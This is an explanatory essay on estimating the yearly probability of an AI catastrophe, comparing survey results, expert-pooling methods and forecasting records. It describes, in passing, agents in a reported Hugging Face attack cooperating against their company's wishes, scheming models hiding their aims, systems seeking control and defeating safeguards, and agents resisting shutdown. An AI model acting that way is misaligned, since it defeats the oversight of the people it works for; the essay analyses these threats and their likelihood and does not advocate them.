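OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since then AI has not caused a million deaths, human extinction or an irreversible loss of control. This record gives us a very loose upper limit on the yearly risk. If the risk was h each year, the chance of four years without such a catastrophe was (1 − h)⁴. Ruling out any value of h that makes this chance less than 5% gives an upper limit of about 53%.

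The record alone therefore doesn't rule out a yearly risk of one in two. Lowering that upper limit to Christiano's 4% would take 74 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 1% would take almost 300. We can't get a longer record by counting from the 1950s, when AI research began, because the programs of that time could not have taken over anything. The same objection applies to much of the last four years, and if only systems like those of 2026 are dangerous, the relevant record is a few months long.

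The years without a catastrophe should still lower our estimate a little. Suppose we had thought in 2022 that AI was equally likely to carry a risk of 8% a year or no risk. Our estimate for the first year would have been 4%. After four years without a catastrophe, the chance that AI carries the 8% risk falls from 50% to 42%, and our estimate for the fifth year falls to 3.3%. Anyone who held Christiano's view for those reasons would have lowered their estimate slightly, unless they also thought that the systems were becoming more dangerous.

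### What near misses add

Since catastrophes are rare, risk analysts also study precursors, the smaller failures that might have grown into one. They can multiply the number of precursors expected in a year by the chance that a given one escalates. If there were ten serious break-outs a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating, the yearly risk would be about 1%.

But we don't know the chance that a break-out will escalate. If ten have happened and none has escalated, the same method as before gives an upper limit of 26% on that chance, which is hardly more informative than the record of quiet years. Precursors are more useful as evidence about particular steps. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents would cooperate against their company's wishes, but not whether they would resist being shut down for good.

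The number of precursors can overstate or understate the risk. It will rise if companies monitor their agents better or run more of them, even if each agent is no more dangerous than before. Engineers also repair the weakness that caused each incident, so the next one may be less likely to escalate. But a dangerous system might produce no precursors at all. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scheming model, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, would avoid giving people evidence of its plans. The paper also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

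A near miss can make a later catastrophe more likely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a safety technology stops an AI in 2030 that could have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper suggests that safety researchers should also work on turning accidents and near misses into political support for a ban, though it doesn't conclude that we should let accidents happen. A successful safeguard therefore does not always lower the risk in the following years, since the effect depends on how people react.

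### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to divide the route to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole route. The table applies this method to Christiano's causal story, with numbers invented for two imaginary forecasters.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
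|---|---|---|
| AI research becomes automated early enough in the year | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Progress then accelerates rapidly | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The resulting systems seek control | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Irreversible loss of control within the year | 3% | 0.03% |

The forecasters never differ by more than a factor of five on a single step, yet their results differ by a factor of 100. Both could still be reasonable. The table also shows that evidence would help most on automation and control-seeking. If the sceptic accepted the worried forecaster's figure for either step, the sceptic's total would rise fivefold, whereas accepting the figure for acceleration or safeguards would only double it.

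We can use the same reasoning to check whether a person's published estimates are consistent. In November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and the chance of a takeover in that time at significantly more than 10%, both assuming nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that if superintelligence arrives within the year, the chance of a takeover before the year ends is more than 30%. That is high, because superintelligence might arrive in the last month. Perhaps he thinks that less capable systems could also take over, or that a takeover would follow superintelligence very quickly.

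### Which average?

An official who trusts the two imaginary forecasters equally might average their answers to get a single number. The arithmetic mean, which adds the answers and divides by two, is 1.5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is 0.3%. Many forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which also gives 0.3% here because the probabilities are so small. The choice of average alone therefore changes the estimate fivefold.

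*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) made this choice well known among people who study AI risk. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. The questions assumed that someone would build AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the results are not yearly risks. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random person's answer for each step, and their geometric mean was 1.6%.

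The low answers cause the drop. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise that even if it is certain, because multiplying by 100% leaves the result the same. The risk was below 3% in more than half of Bates's artificial forecasts and 50% or more in about one in twenty. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do is worth a lot of money.

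Bates was right to draw attention to the spread of opinion, but 1.6% is the wrong number to act on. If a coin toss decides whether you board a plane with a 1% risk of crashing or one with a 49% risk, your risk is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 9%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would go bankrupt. If one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, as in Bates's own results, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is already more than 1.6%. Readers who replied to him put the arithmetic mean of his artificial forecasts at about 9.7%. Bates answered that the spread is the information that matters and that both averages discard it.

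He also admitted that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers to different steps are correlated. They tend to be, because someone who expects AI to be very capable will give a higher answer at several steps. In our example, mixing the two forecasters' answers at random would produce imaginary people who are worried about automation but sceptical about everything else. The arithmetic mean of all the possible mixtures is 0.6%, less than half of the 1.5% we get by keeping each person's answers together.

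*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for generally using the arithmetic mean to combine experts' probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%. In the essay's example, three experts consider three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric method gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is about 97% when it should be 100%. The geometric method also lets one careless estimate, such as "one in a trillion", pull the result far down.

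A commenter on the essay gave a good counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Nine people think you are very unlikely to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, because the sequence is long. The tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates can be identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can distinguish them.

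Defenders of the geometric mean also have evidence from Metaculus, where averaging the odds geometrically has predicted the answers to yes-or-no questions somewhat better than averaging the probabilities. But those questions get answered, and nobody has tested either method on unprecedented catastrophes. There is a theoretical argument as well. Ideally, we would treat each expert's opinion as evidence and update on it. *Support for geometric pooling* cites a proof that, when the experts start from the same initial probability, an ordinary weighted average cannot match this ideal except in trivial cases.

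Sometimes no average of the experts' probabilities gives the right answer. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts with completely separate evidence each come down to 25%. We should then go down to 10%, because their evidence adds up. If everyone instead starts at 10% and the two experts each rise to 25%, we should go up to 50%.

For the official in our example, the arithmetic mean is the better choice because the two forecasters have rival pictures of how AI works, and one picture is probably about right, as with the two planes. The official can also give the forecasters unequal weight. An official who thinks the worried forecaster has a one in five chance of being right would estimate 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.03%, or about 0.6%. If the two had studied the same evidence and differed only because they chose numbers carelessly, the geometric mean would be more reasonable.

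### How long chains go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of each step often produces a figure that is too low. One reason is that people estimate the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The sceptic may have been thinking of today's agents when giving safeguards a 30% chance of failing. But by that step, the agents have been through an intelligence explosion and are seeking control, so they should be much better at defeating safeguards. The same mistake can also make the figure too high, because a company that had watched its systems improve so quickly might be more alarmed and better prepared.

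Long lists of steps also lower the result. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, and almost any event can be divided into ten steps. Some of those steps should be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, but people are reluctant to write 99%, so each extra step lowers the result more than it should. Bates tested this by merging his six steps into four. Fewer of the artificial forecasts then had a very low risk, but the geometric mean hardly changed, so the number of steps doesn't explain most of his result.

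The most serious bias comes from omitting other routes to catastrophe. The four steps above describe only a takeover that follows an intelligence explosion. If systems short of superintelligence had a 0.5% chance of taking over within the year, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.03% to 0.53%. Nearly all of the risk would come from a route the sceptic had not considered, and more careful work on the original steps would not correct the omission. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of one route, so the result is best read as a minimum for the probability of catastrophe.

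### Starting from survival

Cappelen and his co-authors identify four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might be compatible with our survival, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so to get the chance of destruction we multiply the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier defences have failed. The table gives Cappelen and colleagues' illustrative figures.

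| Type of forecaster | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

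Someone who gives each of the four defences between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.) Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and the risk is at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at 5% or below.

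Like our chain of steps, this argument multiplies four conditional probabilities, but its critics have to say which defence will work and why, rather than point to the weakest step in a disaster story. Starting from ways to survive helps to correct for forgotten routes to disaster, but it creates the opposite bias, because forgetting a way to survive makes the risk look too high. The paper acknowledges that there may be other survival stories. A careful forecaster would try both approaches and worry if the answers were far apart.

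These figures cover a few thousand years, so none of them is a probability for next year. They also exclude cases in which AI systems rule but leave people much freedom in their private lives, though Christiano would count those as takeovers. The conversion formula doesn't help, because it spreads the risk evenly, whereas a pessimist would surely expect most of the danger to come when extremely powerful AI first appears. Over 3,000 years, it turns even the pessimist's 65.6% into less than 0.04% a year, about a hundredth of Christiano's figure.

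To adapt the method to twelve months, we have to estimate every defence again. Time is now the strongest defence, because AI may not become powerful enough before the year ends. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it doesn't. If it does, suppose a government or company has a 10% chance of stopping the project, alignment has a 50% chance of working, and oversight has a 40% chance. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 2.7%. These inputs are also invented, but the result again depends heavily on the chance that AI becomes powerful enough within the year. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the risk would fall to 0.27%, and it could not exceed 1% even if every other defence failed.

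### Writing the scenario first

A forecaster can't assign a probability to a route that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find more routes, based on American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One year the government described a car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time and wind direction. With that much detail, an insurer could look up which of its customers had offices in the affected area.

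For AI, one group would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who price risks, would then estimate how likely it is in a given period and how large the loss would be. The organisers would combine these estimates with those for real incidents, publish the result and commission the next story. The two groups should stay independent, presumably because people who have written a vivid story are likely to overestimate its chances.

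The expected yearly loss from each kind of catastrophe is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss, and the total is the sum over all the kinds that people have observed or imagined. If a scenario has a frequency of 0.2% a year and would kill a million people, its expected loss is 2,000 deaths a year. An analyst who relies on past events and has only a one in four chance of noticing this danger will, on average, count 500 of those deaths and miss 1,500. In the paper's model, this analyst always underestimates the expected loss. Writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, before the analyst has had time to catch up.

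Adding up many scenarios is a good remedy for chains that describe only one route, as long as the scenarios don't overlap. But the model relies on the generous assumption that underwriters' errors in judging the size of a loss cancel out on average. Underwriters have priced hurricanes for generations and can compare their estimates with real damage. They have no such check for an AI takeover, and if they all overestimate or all underestimate the loss, adding more scenarios will not correct the error.

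The method also assumes that the chance of each kind of catastrophe stays the same over time. Like a constant hazard rate, this is a weak assumption for the coming year when AI is improving quickly, and the underwriters would have to re-estimate the frequencies whenever a much more capable AI model appeared. Another gap for the coming year is that the method concentrates on sudden shocks and deliberately leaves out slow changes, such as a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems.

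## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Christiano's 4% might reflect unusual insight or just an unusually anxious temperament. One way to check a personal estimate is to ask many other people. Researchers have done this several times, and the typical answers for very large losses from AI by 2030 range from one in 10,000 to more than one in five. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and the people surveyed.

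### The Delphi study

The survey of 272 experts that produced the 21.5% figure is at the top of this range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

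If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and the centralization of power at 18%. The experts also estimated the risks assuming "pragmatic" mitigations, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The researchers deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

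The eighteen risks overlap heavily, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under two headings. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

The figures also depend on a generous threshold. An outcome qualified if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. False information seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but it could easily cost $100 billion. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

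Even $100 billion is not a very high threshold. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion. AI causes only part of these losses, but an expert who added up losses over five years would reach the threshold much sooner than one who pictured a single disaster.

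The institute, a group that studies forecasting, has asked the same panel about a low and a high threshold of harm. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The estimate for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Nobody has asked the Delphi experts about deaths alone, so we can't say how much lower than 21.5% their estimate would be. Journalists have not always noticed this problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or harm "that could kill millions".

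The format may also have pushed the figures up. People who divide probability among a list of categories tend to spread it too evenly. An expert who had no idea and gave each of the five levels 20 points would have put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, almost exactly the study's highest figure. And because Saeri and colleagues report means, a worried minority can raise the figures a lot. If one expert in five says 90% and the rest say 5%, the mean is 22%. The experts did disagree sharply about how many points to put on the top level.

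The study is still useful for ranking risks, which was its purpose, because a fault that inflates all 24 figures alike has little effect on their order. The study warns that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. It also acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts with trackable invitations, 163 took part.

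### Asking people who already worry

Selection matters even more in a February 2026 survey. The organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

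People who think AI is harmless seldom work on AI safety, and the organizers of such a summit would be unlikely to invite any who did. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the field's leaders believe, but weak evidence of how large the risk is. Some of these people joined the field because they had studied the evidence, which makes their opinions somewhat more informative, but we can't tell from their answers how many did.

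The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round the selection problem in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For more than four months they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

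| What AI causes | Who | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

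The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. The relative gap is therefore wider for the near future, which is the period that matters for a claim about the next twelve months. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate, even with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and the experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes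 an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters were less worried than the experts only partly because they expected slower progress. When both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The remaining difference is about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and a mathematics competition provides almost no evidence that the superforecasters were wrong about that.

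We can't settle the matter by trusting the most accurate forecasters either. Across all the questions checked so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

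The organisers could not wait for the answers to questions about dates after 2030, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This supports the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters did better because they were good at predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

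The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 1% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These answers are much easier to interpret than the earlier ones because the assumptions are stated. However, the institute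 revised an early report on the panel after a critic found an error in how it had framed one question.

The next table converts each group's figure into a yearly rate, on the crude assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Group | Event | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% in five years | 4.7% |
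| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 1% by 2030 | 0.2% |
| Same experts, slow progress | Same | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.02% |
| Hadshar, AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% by 2030 | 0.04% |
| Hadshar, superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.01% by 2030 | 0.001% |

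The top rate is for a far milder event than Christiano's 4%, so it can't be used to support his figure. None of these groups estimated the chance of an irreversible loss of control within a year, so no survey supports it. The panel's 1% can't simply replace it, because people could lose control without a tenth of them dying. The panel also answered in the spring, before the July attack on Hugging Face.

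Forecasters agree much more closely when they have a historical record to work from, which they lack for AI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and the forecasts ranged from 10% to 30%. Four pandemics in the past hundred years had passed that threshold, which implies a chance of about 33%, so the forecasters could start from that figure and debate how far to depart from it.

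### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic to trust an estimate, and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster could start from a reference class, a set of similar past events, as an insurer starts from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. But we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

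We could also trust these probabilities if they came from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governments develop.

That leaves personal judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that no record could show that someone is good at judging very unlikely events. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, that one will exaggerate a one-in-a-million chance ten thousandfold. But such events almost never happen, and a forecast of 1% loses hardly any points when they don't. We would need about a hundred million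 forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be fairly sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

Under the first of these rules, a forecaster who makes the opposite mistake and gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose the higher end of the plausible range.

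Their last objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is a weak one. The economist Tim Harford has a similar complaint about P(doom), the popular shorthand for someone's probability that AI ends in disaster. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that people who struggle to keep all the considerations in mind make up a number. Even Hinton, who offered 10% to 20% himself, said on CNN that the numbers were wild guesses and that people were "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports.

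### What happens if we refuse a number

Governments still need these estimates, even though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are guesses, and probably right that no forecaster's record can show who is guessing well. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if the disaster were otherwise going to happen. A government that rejects it only because the danger is too remote is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, but nobody can challenge that probability because the government hasn't stated it.

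Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a respectable political principle for deciding how to act when the risk is unknown, but it is no reason to think the risk is low.

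Probability forecasts can also be useful for events without close precedents. In mid-December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that it would do so before 2023. By 11 February their forecast had risen to 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th. The trend was at least as informative as any single figure. Wars are much more common than AI takeovers, so this example shows only that forecasts can help with events that aren't routine.

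Sometimes a decision requires only an estimate of how much an action would change the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That number is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. However, the calculation still depends on an estimate of the reduction, which may be as hard to make as an estimate of the risk itself.

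The critique is also slightly weaker than it was, because people can now study the July attack on Hugging Face and measure how much research AI does inside the companies. Both give evidence about the early steps of Christiano's story. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the last step, from superintelligence to a takeover, is about as strong as before.

### Why an uneventful year settles almost nothing

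One might hope that time will show who is right. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of irreversible loss of control is 4% or 0.1%. A year then passes without one. The chance of a quiet year was 96% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so the probability of the first view is now:

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.999) = 0.49

The odds between the two views have moved from even to about 49 to 51. If the official had averaged the two views, the overall risk would have fallen from 2.05% to 2.01%. If nothing has happened by next autumn, that will be only very weak evidence that Christiano was wrong.

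Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.999/0.96, or about 1.04. At that rate, the odds would take about 75 years to reach 20 to 1. The systems will have changed beyond recognition long before then, so nobody will be able to run this test in practice. Christiano's three-year figure is a little easier to check, because he expects the risk to rise. If we start with even odds between his 15% risk over three years and a rival estimate of 0.3%, three years without a catastrophe would shift the odds to about 54 to 46 in favour of the rival estimate.

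A catastrophe would be far more informative. One irreversible loss of control would move even odds to 40 to 1 in favour of the 4% view. But people could not use this evidence to regain control, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to update the odds.

### Small numbers and interested parties

People are bad at thinking about small probabilities even when they try hard. A participant in the 2022 tournament recalled others who rated an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Seven people gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero, as if no evidence could change their minds. People also have trouble interpreting the probabilities they hear. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than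 any figure they would call optimistic.

An expert's number can also mislead people because most probabilities they hear from professionals, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from some established procedure. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, imagines a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. You would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Christiano called his figures subjective, but headlines tend to leave that out.

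People may also gain from the estimates they give. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic's shares that could value the company at $2 trillion, and according to Axios, many people thought it was either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A warning that a product might kill everyone also implies that the product is powerful. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which doesn't fit well with the marketing explanation. Within the AI safety community, people can show commitment to the cause by giving a high P(doom). Sceptics have interests too. LeCun, for example, founded an AI company. A motive is a good reason to ask someone for their evidence, but we can't use it to work out how much to adjust their estimate.

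The estimates are also unstable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations, quotes Hinton putting the existential risk at more than 50% in 2024, well above the range he gave CNN two years later. It also quotes the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who says his own estimate rose from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. It is reasonable to revise an estimate when the evidence changes, but one that can quadruple in two years should not carry much weight in a ten-year plan.

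### What forecasters can be scored on

Forecasts of intermediate events are much easier to check. Suppose Christiano's supporters give AI a 50% chance of passing some milestone within a year, and sceptics give it 10%. If AI passes, someone who thought the two camps equally likely to be right should now favour the supporters by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, they should favour the sceptics by 1.8 to 1, which is about as large a shift as 15 years without a catastrophe would produce in the earlier example. Two or three such questions could show within a year which camp is more likely to be right, provided each camp's forecasts really follow from its view of the risk.

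Epoch AI and two partners checked how well 421 forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so they were not a neutral group. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were almost as accurate about machine-learning research tasks. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high", which it did. They also expected three leading companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was about $30 billion.

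These results modestly favour the people who expect disaster, since they evidently can forecast next year's technical progress quite well. They did worse at predicting the technology's effects on the world, which is what forecasting a catastrophe requires.

The choice of milestone matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones in principle, but they complain that the questions are often as narrow as the one about "weakly general" AI. One Metaculus question, for example, defined matching human intelligence as passing graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In 2024, forecasters gave machines a 96% chance of doing this by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little.

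Better milestones are steps towards the catastrophe itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast the length of task that AI can complete (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) and AI's effect on AI research. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, both without conditions and assuming that AI had given a stated share of non-experts a particular laboratory skill. A trial could measure that skill well before 2028, so officials would know in advance which estimate applied.

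Milestone forecasts don't test whether AI systems will seek power. A sceptic could predict every advance in automation correctly and still be sure that the resulting systems won't. To learn anything about that disagreement, the two sides would need to forecast behaviour, such as whether agents in next year's tests will resist being shut down when nobody has given them a reason to.

### When to give a range

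In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely human-level AI was to have extremely bad consequences. He replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This range was more honest than its midpoint, 27.5%, would have been, because giving a single figure implies a precision that Legg plainly didn't have.

A range is better than a single figure when the estimate depends mainly on an assumption that nobody can yet test, or when well-informed people who have seen the same evidence differ by a factor of ten or more. The chance of losing control of AI within a year meets both conditions. But a forecaster can also use a range to avoid ever being wrong. "Between 0.01% and 50%", for example, rules out very little and can't be scored. So it is best to ask for a central figure as well. Sentinel, a team that watches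 for large-scale catastrophes, routinely gives both. In May 2026 its forecasters put the chance of an American strike on Cuban territory by the end of July at "34% (20% to 50%)".

Forecasters should explain what a range covers. Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the Delphi experts' average of 21.5%. This interval shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, which shows how much they disagreed. A reader who mistook the first kind of range for the second would think the Delphi experts were nearly unanimous.

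Factors are more useful than percentage points for expressing uncertainty about small probabilities. "1%, give or take two points" would include negative probabilities, so it is better to write "1%, but it could be ten times lower or five times higher". When the possible loss is very large, the upper end of such a range can matter more to a decision than the middle.

It also helps if forecasters state their assumptions separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single P(doom) figures because a high one may mean either that people can't prevent the catastrophe or that they could but won't. To use invented numbers, a forecaster could instead put the chance of irreversible loss of control by December 2027 at 3% if the companies keep racing and 1% if they slow down, and call the two equally likely, which gives 2% overall. The forecaster could add that informed colleagues' estimates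 range from 0.01% to 10%, and that full automation of AI research before the summer would double the overall figure. An official who received this would know what the forecaster was assuming, and by the summer could check whether AI research had been fully automated.

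## Which decision rules apply to a small, disputed chance of a very large loss?

An official who hears that the risk for the coming year is about 2%, with informed estimates ranging from 0.01% to 10%, still has to choose a policy. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. These rules can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on the facts, as an invented example shows.

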